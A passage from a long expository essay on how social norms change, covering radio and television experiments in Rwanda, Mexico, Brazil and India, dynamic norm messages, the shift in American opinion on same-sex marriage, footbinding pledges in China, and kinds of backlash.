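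The clearest difference in behaviour came at a farewell party. The researchers gave each community a portable stereo with cassettes and suggested that the participants decide how to share it. Somebody usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority. Nobody objected in five of the six control communities, but in five of the six *New Dawn* communities at least one person did, for instance by suggesting that the group itself look after the stereo.

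*New Dawn* listeners also seemed readier to say in public what they had said in private. In individual interviews, both they and the control groups reported considerable mistrust in their communities. When researchers asked again in front of neighbours, 39% of comments in the control groups denied any mistrust, compared with 7% in the *New Dawn* groups. If people answered honestly in the interviews, the control groups falsified their views in public more often.

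Paluck concludes that people who want to reduce prejudiced behaviour may do better to target social norms than personal beliefs. Her experiment supports this less directly than it seems, because most of her questions about norms weren't about what other people do or approve of. For example, she asked whether respondents advise their children to marry within their own group, and whether "we should keep quiet" when we disagree. Respondents could answer both from their own convictions. Answers to the question most plainly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, did not clearly differ between the experiment's groups.

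The group discussions provide better evidence of a change in perceived norms. *New Dawn* listeners more often described marriage between ethnic groups as an example that could change families and communities (27% of comments, compared with 5.7% in the control groups). Only people in the control groups called such marriages a private choice.

Unsurprisingly, some beliefs didn't change, since both groups already agreed strongly with them. Others had more room to change but didn't. Many participants had lived through the events the programme was trying to explain, and one said the violence had come "like a sudden rain", although the programme taught that violence escalates gradually.

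With only twelve communities, a few outspoken people could have caused much of the difference in the discussions about the stereo. The experiment also ended after a year, so it doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

Paluck suspects that listening in groups mattered, because people could hear their neighbours laugh, object and cheer for the couple. But everyone in her experiment listened in a group, so she couldn't test this. She also cites scholars of the genocide who argue that leaders, neighbours and broadcasters had made killing seem appropriate, and that many killers were not acting on personal prejudice. So the process that may have helped *New Dawn* can also spread a norm of violence.

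### Hearing the same story alone

In 2013 the political scientist Eric Arias compared private and public listening in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. He worked with UNESCO on the program, a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The script described beating women as something citizens of Quialana believed was wrong, rather than simply as wrong.

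The community had a loudspeaker on the roof of its town hall, but steep slopes blocked the sound from some of the houses. This allowed Arias to compare four groups:

- Some households within the loudspeaker's reach received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall.
- The other households within its reach could hear the broadcast but received no invitation.
- Some households beyond its reach received the soap opera on a CD. The staff who delivered it hinted that the family might be the only one to get a copy.
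- The other households beyond its reach received nothing.

Arias chose at random which households would receive invitations and CDs. Over the next few days, researchers questioned 340 people in 200 households.

The CD had no detectable effect. People whose households had been invited to the cafeteria were much more likely than CD recipients to say the community saw violence against women as a serious problem (a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations). They were also 20 percentage points more likely both to sign a petition for a support group and to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. Both groups received the same story, including its claims about what local people believed, but only the invited households had been told that others would be listening.

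Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria. Many others apparently listened from home or just outside, and knowing about the event may have mattered more than attending it. The broadcast also changed beliefs about the norm among people within reach who had not been invited, though the evidence that it changed their attitudes and actions was weaker. Conversations after the meeting could explain part of this difference.

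The broadcast also made invited people more pessimistic than CD recipients about whether the next generation of men would abuse women less. Arias suggests that the event drew attention to how common the violence was, or that people expected some men to react badly to growing opposition. A public message can make people think both that their neighbours disapprove of a practice and that the practice is widespread.

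The most serious doubt is that the loudspeaker's reach was not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that people on either side of the sound boundary were otherwise alike. The two areas were similar on the characteristics Arias checked, and the results held among households within 300 metres of the town hall. However, the study covers only one community, and its question about personal beliefs asked whether violence against women happened in Quialana, so someone could answer yes while approving of it.

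People who had heard the broadcast may have learned only what they were supposed to tell an interviewer. Arias replies that this would still be a change in the norm. That is true of what people say in public, but it would not help a woman whose husband still beats her. An experiment in Uganda gives some reason to think that behaviour can change too. In *Silence Begets Violence*, Green et al. (2018) showed villagers dramas that encouraged them to speak out about violence against women. They found that people became less inclined to punish those who reported such violence, and that the number of incidents fell substantially.

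Public delivery isn't always necessary. The husbands in Riyadh changed their behaviour after each privately saw how the men in his session had answered. These were real answers, and he knew some of the men, whereas the CD's listeners heard a claim in a soap opera. A husband could also sign his wife up for the job service without waiting for his neighbours to do the same. Common knowledge should matter most when acting alone is risky, as it was in Marta's office.

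### Soap operas in Brazil and cable television in India

Studies of television cover far more people over much longer periods than these experiments, but they provide less evidence about why people changed. In Brazil the average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births. Over much of this period the television network Globo was expanding across the country, and its evening soap operas showed families far smaller than most viewers' own. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 of these programmes, 72% had no children and another 21% had one.

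La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compared areas that received Globo's signal at different times, using census data for 3,475 areas from 1970 to 1991. In data on individual women from 1980 onwards, Globo coverage was associated with a fall in the yearly chance of giving birth equal to about 6% of the average, similar to the fall associated with two extra years of education. The fall was larger among poorer and less educated women. It was also larger among women over 25, with no clear effect on younger ones, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

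Globo did not choose its first broadcast areas at random, so its arrival may have coincided with other changes. But births started falling only after the signal arrived, and governments had granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours.

Some of the results also suggest that the soap operas themselves influenced births, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to general modernisation or to couples spending their evenings watching television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's programmes. Globo's effect on births was strongest among women close in age to the main characters, while a rival network that showed imported programmes had no clear effect.

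Census records include births but not opinions, so La Ferrara and colleagues could not tell whether viewers came to want smaller families or stopped worrying that their relatives would disapprove of them. Many couples may have wanted fewer children all along.

Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) used questions about attitudes from a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages for the first time during the second or third year. Women there became less accepting of wife-beating, less inclined to prefer sons and more independent in household decisions, and fertility fell. The changes appeared within a year of cable's arrival, which is fast for attitudes that many scholars consider deeply rooted.

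Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and could reproduce most of these results, but they found several weaknesses:

- Cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up just over half of the women surveyed.
- One of the six questions about wife-beating differed from the published description. That description mentioned a wife whose family had not provided expected gifts, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money.
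- Without that question, the effect on tolerance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant. If the measure was whether a woman rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect.
- The survey may have been too small to detect effects of this size reliably, which makes it more likely that some of the significant results were due to chance.

Jensen and Oster responded to an earlier replication paper, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, in which Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that women's autonomy rose specifically in households without a television. These women may have watched at other people's homes or been influenced by neighbours who had cable. Influence from neighbours would be a social effect, but the survey did not measure what women thought their neighbours believed. Cable could also have changed what women told interviewers without changing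 their private attitudes.

Of the four main studies, only Arias's was designed to separate private persuasion from the effect of knowing that others had heard the same thing. Paluck tried to measure personal beliefs and perceived norms separately, but several of her questions mixed the two. The Brazilian and Indian research provides better evidence that television can accompany changes across large populations than that it causes such changes by shifting perceived norms.

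### Telling people that others are changing

A campaign for an unpopular practice can discourage people from adopting it by reporting how many others have. If it tells people that 30% of Americans are trying to eat less meat, it also tells them that 70% are not, which gives anyone who wants to follow the majority more reason to keep eating meat.

A *dynamic norm message* avoids this by describing a change. For example, readers might learn that 30% of Americans have started trying to eat less meat over the past five years, so they see that the practice is growing even though it is still a minority one. The psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton tested such messages in their 2017 article *Dynamic norms promote sustainable behavior, even if it is counternormative*. In online experiments, people who read about the trend became more interested in eating less meat than people who read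 only about the current share.

Sparkman and Walton then gave the messages to customers waiting to buy lunch at a café. About 34% of those who read about the trend ordered a meatless meal, compared with 17% of those who read the version without a trend and 21% of those who read about something unrelated. The study measured what people ordered rather than what they said they would order, but it covered only one meal, and the customers had read about meat a few minutes before choosing it.

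They proposed that people who hear about a trend expect it to continue and adjust early to the norm they think is coming. People may also infer that the issue matters to others, since people rarely give up a pleasant habit for no reason. In later work, Sparkman and Walton added that seeing others change can convince people that change is possible. A man who thinks he could never give up meat may reconsider when he hears that many people like him have cut down.

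Not all later studies have found the effect. In 2021 Aldoh, Sparks and Harris reported that information about a growing minority did not make people more motivated to eat less meat. The doubling of orders at one café may therefore not be the usual effect of a trend message.

People's responses to information about norms can also depend on how it is worded and whom it describes. Andrighetto and colleagues describe research by Kuang and Bicchieri, who found that people were more likely to comply with a message phrased as an instruction than with one about what most people consider good behaviour. The wording mattered only when the norm was weak. In experiments by Pretus and others, social media users became 25% less likely to share inaccurate posts on partisan issues when they could see that members of their own group had judged the posts' accuracy. A message about a shift in opinion among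 "Americans" may have little effect on a reader who thinks the people changing their minds are unlike her.

People can also infer that a norm has changed from laws and court rulings, such as the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. In the experiments on renewable energy mandates, a new law's effect on perceived support depended partly on what participants had been told about whether the government represented the will of the people.

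### A false trend that comes true

Granovetter's model can show what might happen when a campaign falsely claims that a practice is spreading, if people respond to the share of adopters they *expect* instead of the share they can see. The earlier curve, F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, has its tipping point at 50%, so if 40% of people now follow the practice, that share will normally shrink to zero.

Now suppose a campaign announces a trend that does not yet exist, leading everyone to expect 15 percentage points more adopters than there are. Because they believe it, people behave as though the share were 55%, which raises actual participation to F(55%), or 57.5%. That is past the tipping point, so participation keeps rising even if the campaign stops and people go back to responding only to what they see. It reaches 61%, 66% and 74% in the next three rounds, and eventually everyone joins.

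If the practice starts at 30%, the same message raises it to F(45%), or 42.5%. For one round, the claim looks true. But 42.5% is below the tipping point, so when the campaign stops, participation falls to 39%, then 34%, then 26%. With this curve, a single false message succeeds only if more than 35% of people already follow the practice. The distance to the tipping point thus matters more than whether the claim is true. (Real people would not all believe the message or add the same 15 points, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

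A campaign could end up worse off if the trend it announced stalls. Early joiners would visibly be in a shrinking minority and would have reason to distrust the next announcement. News of the decline may also persuade others to leave, because it is a dynamic norm message for the opposite side.

Even a true trend message could slow the first stage of a change. In the colour game, some players went first because they believed their own choice would make the change happen sooner. If Marta hears that offices everywhere are moving towards earlier hours, she may think the new norm is likely to succeed without her and let somebody else take the first risk. The message should work best on people who are waiting for others to change first, rather than on those who would have gone first themselves.

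### From lunch orders to moral views

The evidence from cafés is a weak guide to how people would respond to a claim that moral opinion is changing. Some people eat less meat for moral reasons, but others do it for their health or to save money. Ordering a vegetarian lunch also doesn't commit anyone to a position, since the same customer can have a burger tomorrow. Openly changing one's view on abortion or blasphemy is harder to reverse the next day, and it may strain friendships.

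Sparkman and Walton's mechanisms should also apply to moral views, some more than others. Someone who expects a new view to become the majority one may start expressing it early, or at least stop arguing against it, whatever they privately think. Learning that change is possible helps a person who wants to break a habit, but it should matter less for moral views, since few people keep their view of euthanasia because they doubt they can change it. Learning that an issue matters to others might make someone think about it properly for the first time, or it might equally make them repeat the new view to avoid giving offense.

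As in a cascade, a growing number of converts is evidence about a moral question only if they changed their minds because they had learned something. Someone who knows only that the number is growing has a better reason to change what she says than what she thinks. People who dislike the new view may treat the trend as a reason to resist.

When broadcasts and trend messages work, they do so partly by changing people's beliefs about others. Andrighetto and Vriens argue that this is probably much easier than changing someone's own view of what is right. The Rwandan and Mexican results fit that argument, although both studies measured personal belief imperfectly.

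A broadcast can let people know that others are hearing the same message, which a privately read trend message can't do. A customer who reads about meat in a café queue learns what other people are doing, but not that they have read the same thing. She can order a salad without their knowing or joining her. Somebody who wants to reject a moral norm openly may need to know that others will do so too, so a private message could easily change what she eats for lunch without changing the opinions she expresses in public. A chatbot that tells each user separately that opinion is shifting would have the same limitation as the CDs in Quialana, unless users knew that others were hearing it too.

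## How opinion on same-sex marriage changed

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a popular example of a moral norm that tipped. In 1988, 11.6% of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, agreed that homosexual couples should have the right to marry. When the polling company Gallup first asked in 1996 whether the law should recognise such marriages, 27% said it should. Support in Gallup's polls peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and has slipped since.

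| Year | General Social Survey (%) | Gallup (%) | Legal and political events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12 | – | |
| 1996 | – | 27 | Congress bars federal recognition of same-sex marriages |
| 2004 | 31 | 42 | Massachusetts becomes the first state to allow them |
| 2008 | 39 | 40 | Connecticut follows |
| 2010 | 46 | 44 | |
| 2012 | 49 | 50 in May, 53 in November | President Obama announces his support |
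| 2013 | – | 53 in May, 54 in July | The Supreme Court strikes down part of the 1996 law |
| 2015 | – | 60 in May, 58 in July | The Supreme Court makes same-sex marriage legal nationwide |
| 2016 | 59 | 61 | |
| 2022 | – | 71 | Congress repeals the 1996 law |

*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) compared this rise with trends in hundreds of other attitudes in the General Social Survey. The median attitude moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and 95% moved by less than one point. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, about seven times as fast as the median.

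### A jump or a climb?

This change was still slow by the standards of a threshold model. Participation in Granovetter's crowd rose from a third to three quarters in a single round, while support in Gallup's polls took 23 years to rise from 35% to 71%.

Support for same-sex marriage did grow faster after 2004. In the General Social Survey, it rose by about 1.2 points a year from 1988 to 2004, 2.3 a year from 2004 to 2012, and 2.5 a year from 2012 to 2016. These rates use the figures that Demo Memo (2013) lists for 2004 to 2012. Gallup's largest yearly gain was nine points, from 44% in May 2010 to 53% in May 2011, but support was 48% in its next poll, that December. Chance alone can easily produce a four-point difference between two polls of a thousand people each.

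Gallup polled shortly before and after several of the main events, and support for same-sex marriage barely changed. It was 50% a few days before Obama's announcement and 53% six months later. It changed by one or two points around each of the Supreme Court rulings of 2013 and 2015. The only large change after a ruling followed the June 2003 decision that struck down the remaining state laws against gay sex. The share of Americans who said gay or lesbian relations should be legal fell from 60% in early May to 48–50% in July.

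The way a poll asks a question can shift the result as much as several years of real change in opinion. In March 2004, 33% of people supported same-sex marriage when Gallup asked about it without first asking about other gay rights. In May, Gallup asked about other gay rights first, and 42% supported it. When Gallup offered civil unions as an alternative that November, only 21% chose marriage.

A smooth national trend could also hide sudden local changes. If a hundred towns each tipped overnight but in different years, the national figure would rise steadily. Surveys like these cannot rule this out, because they sample scattered individuals rather than whole congregations or circles of friends. But they show no sign that the country as a whole tipped.

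### The turn in the early 1990s

The closest thing to a jump came before any state allowed same-sex marriage. Since 1973 the General Social Survey has also asked whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share of people who said it was "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993.

Rosenfeld finds that each generation had been slowly becoming more disapproving until 1991, though Smith (2011), in *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality*, describes the same years as a time of little change. After 1991, people in their twenties, forties and sixties all became less disapproving at the same time. Generational replacement can't explain that, so something must have affected all of them in those years.

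Rosenfeld suggests that Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign contributed to the change in opinion. Clinton promised to end the ban on gay people in the military, and he spoke of gay people as part of a common America when he accepted his party's nomination. Most Americans had no openly gay friends at the time, and people rely more on political leaders when they have no experience of their own. But the evidence for Clinton's influence is mainly that the campaign and the change in opinion coincided, which Rosenfeld acknowledges is not proof.

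Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019), in *Coming out in America*, propose that the AIDS epidemic changed gay people's incentive to come out, and that the political mobilisation that followed changed public opinion. They also find a break in the trend, and call their evidence for the influence of the 1992 election "suggestive". Their comparison of states is more informative, because Clinton's campaign was national but AIDS affected some states far more than others. Opinion changed more in states with higher AIDS rates. They estimate that approval in low-AIDS states would have changed 50% more between the 1970s and the 1990s if those states had had the same AIDS rate as high-AIDS ones. But high-AIDS states may have differed in other ways that made opinion there easier to change.

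Most people answered the General Social Survey face toface. Some of the eleven-point drop may therefore reflect a change in what people were willing to tell an interviewer, and no list experiment from those years can show how much.

### Replacement and changes of mind

Opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. In 2012, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 30% of those aged 67 or over. Suppose 2% of adults die each year, all from the older group, and new adults with the younger group's views replace them. Support would rise by 0.02 × 32, or 0.64 points a year, a little over a third of the actual pace.

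Decomposition studies measure how much opinion changed within each birth cohort and attribute the remaining change to cohort replacement, the shifting mix of cohorts in the population. Rosenfeld cites an estimate by the sociologist Dawn Baunach that replacement accounts for less than half of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Pew Research Center polls are consistent with this estimate. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013, support rose from 17% to 31% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980.

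Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used answers from the same 1,378 people in 2008, 2014 and 2016 to find out why people changed their minds. They compared each person's answers over time, so a stable trait such as a liberal upbringing could not produce the results. People who went from having no gay friends or relatives they knew of to having at least one became about 20 percentage points more likely to support same-sex marriage. People also became more supportive when they went to church less, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education.

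Most people's circumstances changed little in those eight years. The share who knew of a gay friend or relative rose only from 64.0% to 71.3%, and 7.3% of 20 points is about 1.5 points. Support for full marriage rights in the panel rose by 13 points. Lee and Mutz attribute about four of those points to all the causes they measured combined. The other nine came from influences they did not measure, which could include the media, new arguments, or people's tendency to copy one another.

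Contact with gay people probably mattered more over a longer period. In Newsweek surveys that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans with a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. He estimates that having such a friend or acquaintance would raise a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from 35% to 53%. His estimate compares different people, and gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be sympathetic, so it may overstate the effect of contact. Lee and Mutz tested whether growing support had led to more contact and still found that contact increased support.

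Coming out fits the threshold model better than opinion does. Each gay man who comes out makes it slightly safer for the next, and someone unwilling to come out in 1985 might have done so after several colleagues had. If the AIDS epidemic led some people to come out earlier, others with higher thresholds could have followed. Coming out could therefore have reinforced itself as it spread, even if the friends and relatives who heard the news changed their minds one at a time. However, none of these studies measured such thresholds.

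The evidence for other explanations is weaker:

- **Politicians.** Lee and Mutz found no sign that Obama's announcement had a particular effect on Democrats or Black Americans, or that people in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage changed more than others. Republicans in the panel moved further than Democrats, who had started out more supportive. By 2012 politicians seem to have been following public opinion more than leading it, although Clinton may have had more influence twenty years earlier.
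- **Television.** In a 2006 study of American students, Edward Schiappa and colleagues found less prejudice among those who watched more of *Will & Grace*, a comedy with gay characters, especially among students with few gay acquaintances. But students who were already tolerant may have been more willing to watch it.
- **Reframing.** Campaigners increasingly presented marriage as a matter of love and commitment. In Massachusetts they introduced legislators to married same-sex couples in their districts, and opponents failed to overturn the court ruling that had legalised such marriages there. When Gallup asked supporters nationally for their reasons in 2012, 32% mentioned equal rights and another 32% mentioned love or personal choice. They may have adopted these reasons after changing their minds.

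Money is unlikely to explain the change in opinion. In the early 1990s, the leading national groups opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of those in favour, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much.

### Was the support there all along?

In the village with the Sunday rule, most of the rule's public supporters privately opposed it. If Americans had similarly hidden their support for same-sex marriage, secret ballots should have shown more support than polls did, but they didn't. By 2008 supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) cites research by Powell, who found that polls differed from votes more on same-sex marriage than on other ballot questions. Some people may have concealed their opposition from pollsters, or opponents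 may have been more likely to vote.

In November 2012, Coffman and colleagues used a list experiment with 2,516 online workers to test whether people were hiding their views. When asked directly, 18.8% of participants opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage, while the list method implied 23.0%. The standard error of this 4.2-point difference was 3.2, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 10 points. The differences were larger and statistically clear for questions about work. With the list method, the share unhappy about having a lesbian, gay or bisexual manager was 27.0% rather than 16.2%, and the share who would not make it illegal to discriminate against such people in hiring was 24.7% rather than 14.4%.

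A year later, the political scientists Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk ran a list experiment within a large national survey for *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* It had 1,878 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Do Americans Really Support Same-Sex Marriage?* Support was about 60% by the list method, slightly higher than by the direct question, and the researchers found no evidence that people overall were concealing opposition.

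The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither found statistically clear evidence that people hid their views on marriage, and the first paper's larger claim depends mostly on its questions about work. A person can sincerely support same-sex marriage and still be reluctant to admit they would dislike having a gay boss. *Measuring the Sources of Taste Based Discrimination Using List Experiments* (Listo, Muñoz and Sansone) found a similar reluctance in Chile, where people understated their discomfort with gay people at work by 15 to 23 points.

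The samples also differed. The online workers had a median age of 26, and fewer than 16% were Republicans. They may have been embarrassed to oppose same-sex marriage, while people in a conservative town could have been embarrassed to support it. In a national sample, people who hide opposition and people who hide support could cancel each other out. Both experiments also took place after support had reached about 50%, so they can't show what people were hiding in 1988.

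Americans misjudged one another's views on same-sex marriage. In November 2012, 53% told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid, but only 30% thought that most Americans were in favour, while 61% thought most were opposed. In May 2015, when support had reached 60%, only 42% thought that most Americans were in favour. This is pluralistic ignorance, but the majority had only recently formed, and people's estimates of public opinion lagged behind the change.

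The clearest case of concealment involved sexual orientation. In the online experiment, 11.3% of participants said directly that they were not heterosexual, while the list method implied 18.6%. Gay people had been hiding their orientation, and when they came out, some of their friends and relatives sincerely changed their minds.

### What the 2015 ruling changed

Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment on how people would respond, published as *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, they gave more than 1,600 people articles about the coming case. One version described a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage as likely, and another as unlikely. People who read the first version perceived more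 public support for gay marriage and gay people, and also expressed more support themselves.

Tankard and Paluck then studied the real ruling. They surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, the last time about four weeks after the decision. Both liberals and conservatives perceived sharply higher public support for same-sex marriage after the ruling, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate dataset, in which some people were questioned before the ruling and others after it, showed the same pattern.

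Several things could explain why attitudes moved in the experiment but not after the real ruling. Participants answered soon after reading an article about the case, so the effect might have faded within days. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. By the time of the real ruling, most people had heard the arguments for years and had probably settled on a view. The two results agree on perceived norms, and Gallup's polls are consistent with the five-wave study's finding that the ruling itself did not increase private support.

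The five-wave study had no comparison group because everybody heard about the ruling. The timing makes the ruling a likely cause, but people also saw celebrations, rainbow flags and wedding photographs that summer. Paluck and her colleagues had a chance to separate the two influences in May 2022, when a draft Supreme Court decision ending the constitutional right to abortion leaked and protests followed. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, they report that people's own views stayed the same but that people now thought *more* Americans supported legal abortion. This shift in perceived support was about half the size of the one in 2015. It suggests that people infer a norm from how others react to a ruling, and may pay less attention to the decision itself.

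Even after the ruling, many Americans did not realise that most of the country supported same-sex marriage. In 2020, 67% of Americans favoured it, but only 48% thought that most Americans did. This does not contradict the five-wave study, because people can believe that support has grown without concluding that it has passed half.

### Which changes were sudden?

The law changed suddenly. In 2008 only Massachusetts and Connecticut allowed same-sex marriage, and seven years later every state had to. The law could change this quickly without a tipping point in opinion, because a small shift in votes can reverse the result. If support in a state rises steadily from 48% to 52%, a referendum that would have failed now passes. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision was 5–4. Rosenfeld points out that Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote it, was on the Court only because the Senate had rejected Robert Bork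 in 1987, and that Bork would almost certainly have voted the other way.

Politicians can also reverse their positions in a day. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, refused to support same-sex marriage and called for civil unions. In 2012 President Barack Obama, also a Democrat, endorsed same-sex marriage. Perceived norms changed quickly too, at least in the weeks after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling.

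Private attitudes changed more gradually, as far as surveys can measure them, with a possible exception in the early 1990s. The legal outcome still surprised experts, several of whom thought in 2008 or even later that legalisation was a distant prospect. If support in the General Social Survey had kept growing at its 1988–2004 average pace, it would have reached half in about 2020, but it did so in about 2012. Unlike the secret polls in communist Czechoslovakia, these figures were public, but nobody could know that the trend would speed up or how a closely divided Court would vote.

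### Public pledges against footbinding

The end of footbinding in China fits the idea of a tipping point better. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that parents bound their daughters' feet because families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped alone might leave its daughter without a husband, even if every other family also wanted to stop.

From the 1890s, reformers formed associations whose members publicly promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first much safer to keep. An association could succeed with only a small minority of the population, as long as its members had enough sons and daughters to marry one another. Footbinding had lasted for centuries, but in Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from almost all in the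 1890s to almost none by 1919.

The pledges may not be the only reason footbinding declined. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that parents bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that the custom declined when factory-made cloth made this work less valuable. Governments and missionaries also campaigned against footbinding.

Americans could support same-sex marriage without waiting for their neighbours to do the same, so they had less need for a pledge. Coming out is more like giving up footbinding, because a gay person who came out alone could lose friends, family or a job, and was safer when others came out too.

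## Backlash, reversal and fragile norms

Footbinding did not come back, but American support for same-sex marriage has slipped since 2023. People often call a decline like this a *backlash*, but they also use the word for a lost election, hostile bills or a rise in rude remarks, all of which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

### Four things called backlash

Suppose the shops in the village with the Sunday rule now open all week. A year later Dora, who spoke up for the change, is tired of the traffic and decides that the old rule was right. Judith, who always thought so, fills a council meeting with people who agree with her. Ivan, who had only pretended to support opening, hears that the next village has voted to keep its shops shut on Sundays and starts saying what he thinks. The four villagers who had minded the old rule least were keen on opening while everyone was talking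 about it. Now that nobody does, they say, if asked, that it was probably fine either way.

Only Dora has turned against Sunday opening, though a visitor would conclude that the whole village had. Judith has mobilised people who already agreed with her, Ivan has stopped hiding his opposition, and the other four have drifted back as their attention faded.

| What happens | Private attitudes | Data that would point to it |
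|---|---|---|
| Attitudes turn against the change | Become more hostile | The same people, questioned anonymously before and after an event, become more opposed and stay that way |
| Opponents mobilise | Stay the same | Donations, campaigning and voting increase among people who were already opposed |
| Concealed opposition surfaces | Stay the same | Public answers move towards anonymous ones, which don't change |
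| Support drifts back | Weaken | Support falls as attention does, mostly among people who held the view weakly, and more people say they are unsure |

An ordinary poll can't distinguish all of these, because it usually questions different people each time and asks each person either anonymously or in front of an interviewer, but not both.

### After a court ruling

In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) define backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo. To test for it, they gave online participants invented news stories. In one, a court had legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another, the state legislature had. A third described a gay pride parade, and a fourth, used for comparison, was about gun control. Participants then said how warmly they felt towards gay people, whether they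 supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) report that none of the stories about gay rights made their 2,402 participants more hostile. This was true even of evangelical Christians and people who favour social hierarchy, whom the researchers had expected to react most strongly. The researchers also questioned a new sample just after the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2013, one of which allowed same-sex marriage in California, and found that opinion was the same as before. But a story about Oregon is a mild provocation to someone who lives elsewhere, and neither test lasted long enough to detect hostility that built up slowly.

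*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) found signs of a backlash in some states. It used 12 years of test responses from about a million people on Project Implicit, a website that measures both stated attitudes and associations people may be unaware of. In states that legalised same-sex marriage before the 2015 ruling, anti-gay bias had been stable or falling, and after legalisation it fell about twice as fast. In the 15 states that had not legalised it, bias rose just after the ruling.

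States that legalised early may have been about to change faster anyway. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, acknowledges in McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* that attitudes may also have influenced the laws. People also choose whether to visit the website, so a change in who took the tests could look like a change in bias. According to PinkNews' *Homophobia fell faster after same-sex marriage laws, research finds* (2019), the researchers also used a national election survey of more than 10,000 people, but its only round after the ruling was in 2016, so it can't show how long any increase lasted.

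The two teams disagree less than they seem to. The experiment's stories about legalisation concerned only Oregon, so they described no change for people in other states, whereas the ruling changed the law in those 15 states. A national average could also hide a rise in bias there. *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2015) found no large or long-lasting negative reaction among the general public, and the five-wave study of the 2015 ruling found no change in people's own attitudes. If attitudes did worsen in the 15 states, the effect was probably small or brief. The best candidate for a national backlash is still the fall in Gallup's figures after the 2003 decision on gay sex, but acceptance rose over the longer term.

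### The Iowa judges

In April 2009 Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage, when about 27% of Iowans supported it. In November 2010 voters removed three of the justices, the first to lose such a vote in 48 years. Newspapers called it a backlash, but *Elite Mobilization* (2019), by Bishin's team, attributes the result to organising by opponents, not to a shift in public opinion. Surveys found that support in Iowa had risen to about 36% by March 2011.

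The campaign against the judges began 16 months after the ruling. It raised nearly $1 million in six contributions, with only about 18% of the money coming from within Iowa. By comparison, the candidate who defeated the state's governor that year had 13,995 donors. Campaigners recruited pastors and reminded religious voters to turn over the ballot, because the vote on the judges was on the back. About 405,000 people who voted for governor in 2002 skipped the vote on one of these justices, compared with only about 149,000 in 2010. Participation in the judicial vote rose most in counties with many evangelicals, where support for the justices also fell most.

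The donations show who paid for the campaign but don't measure voters' opinions, and county figures can't show how any individual voted. Still, nearly three quarters of Iowans did not support same-sex marriage to begin with, so the judges could have lost without any voter changing their mind. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), the team's later book, extends the argument to the 2015 ruling and Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage.

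### Opinions people had kept to themselves

In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin tested whether news of Donald Trump's popularity made people more willing to oppose immigration publicly. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They truthfully told some participants that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in the 2016 presidential election, and others that Trump had won the wider metropolitan area.

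They then offered each participant a cash bonus for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity and led the other half to expect that other participants from the area would see their choice. Among people who had read that Clinton won, fewer accepted the bonus if they expected others to know. Among those who had read that Trump won, this gap disappeared because more people accepted publicly, while the share who accepted anonymously did not change.

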